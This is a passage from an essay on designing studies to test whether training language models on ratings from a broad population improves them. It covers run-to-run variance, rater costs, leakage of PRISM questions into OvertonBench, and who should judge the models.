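Adding more questions can't make up for too few training runs. Suppose the coverage of otherwise identical models varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.02. With 280 questions and one run per pool, this variation cuts the chance of detecting a 0.05 gap from 80% to about 32%. Five runs per pool would raise it to about 63%. Nobody seems to have measured this variation for coverage, so a small pilot should measure it first.

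The human ratings would be expensive. With about 60 participants per question and three questions per participant, as in OvertonBench, 280 questions would require about 5,600 people. Showing each person eight responses per question would cover two training runs of each of the four models. With more runs, researchers could show each person a random selection of the responses. An LLM judge would be much cheaper, but its known errors are as large as the differences researchers are trying to find.

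### Keeping the test questions out of the training data

PRISM is a natural choice for training data and OvertonBench for testing, but 45 of OvertonBench's 60 questions come from PRISM, including whether there is life after death and whether piracy is theft. A model trained on PRISM may have already learned which responses people preferred to those questions. This problem, called leakage, makes a test a poor guide to how a model handles new questions.

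If test questions leak into the training data, any advantage the broad-input model shows might apply only to questions that the raters had already judged. A developer wants to know whether a few thousand people's ratings change how the model responds to the millions of questions that nobody rated. Leakage would not necessarily favour the broad-input model, since both pools would have rated responses to the same prompts.

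Dropping the 45 questions leaves only 15, all political, which could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.22 or more if the standard deviation is 0.3. Removing the matching conversations from the training data is better, but researchers would have to search for paraphrases as well as identical wording. Poole-Dayan and colleagues started with about 70 suitable PRISM questions and cut them to 45 partly because many were near-duplicates, including several about belief in God. Writing new questions would be safest, and researchers need more questions anyway.

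Wu and Bodhwani warn that two datasets with different names can share a source. GlobalOpinionQA, for example, includes questions from the World Values Survey, so it would be a weak test of a model trained on that survey's answers. They also distinguish several kinds of generalisation, such as to new questions, new groups and later periods, and success at one doesn't establish success at the others.

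In *PRISM-X*, the trained models' advantage was no smaller in conversations about emotional wellbeing, a subject the original study didn't cover. This suggests that preferences carry over to a new subject. But the participants had all supplied training ratings, so the study doesn't show that the models would suit other people equally well.

### Choosing whose judgment counts

Asking the people who supplied the ratings to judge the result is partly circular. The model has learned from their individual choices, so their approval may show only that the training worked. Recruiting new people from the same population avoids this problem, but they will still tend to favor a model trained on people like them. If one model learned from a sample of Americans and the other from software engineers in London, Americans will probably prefer the first. That preference would show that matching raters to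 users is useful, but it wouldn't show that broad input is useful in itself.

Having both populations judge both models would help separate the effect of broad input from home advantage. Suppose the school-phone town trains one chatbot on ratings from a cross-section of residents and another on ratings from teachers. Residents and teachers whose ratings weren't used in training then rate, on a five-point scale, how well each chatbot represents their views. The broad-input chatbot leads by 0.6 among residents but trails by 0.2 among teachers. A study that asked only residents would have missed that teachers rated it lower. If the broad-input chatbot had also led among teachers, home advantage could not explain the result.

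Sometimes the population that supplied the input is still the right one to ask. Huang and colleagues define success as behaviour consistent with a particular public's preferences, and argue that developers must say which public they mean. If a town writes rules for its own chatbot, the opinions of people elsewhere matter little to whether it follows the town's wishes. Where possible, the judges should still be residents who didn't take part in writing the rules, because the chatbot is supposed to serve the whole town.

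Personalisation is the clearest case for asking the same people again, since only they can say whether a model suits them. During the two-year delay in *PRISM-X*, the share of participants who used language models daily rose from 5% to 32%. Despite this change, they were probably still suitable judges of models trained on their old ratings, because 92% agreed that their earlier description of how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences.

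If a developer claims that broad input makes a general-purpose assistant better for everyone, the judges should come from the people who will use it, including groups that neither pool contained. For example, only Kenyan raters could show whether a model trained on Americans' ratings represents disagreement among Kenyans better than one trained on ratings from the developer's staff, or just represents Americans better.
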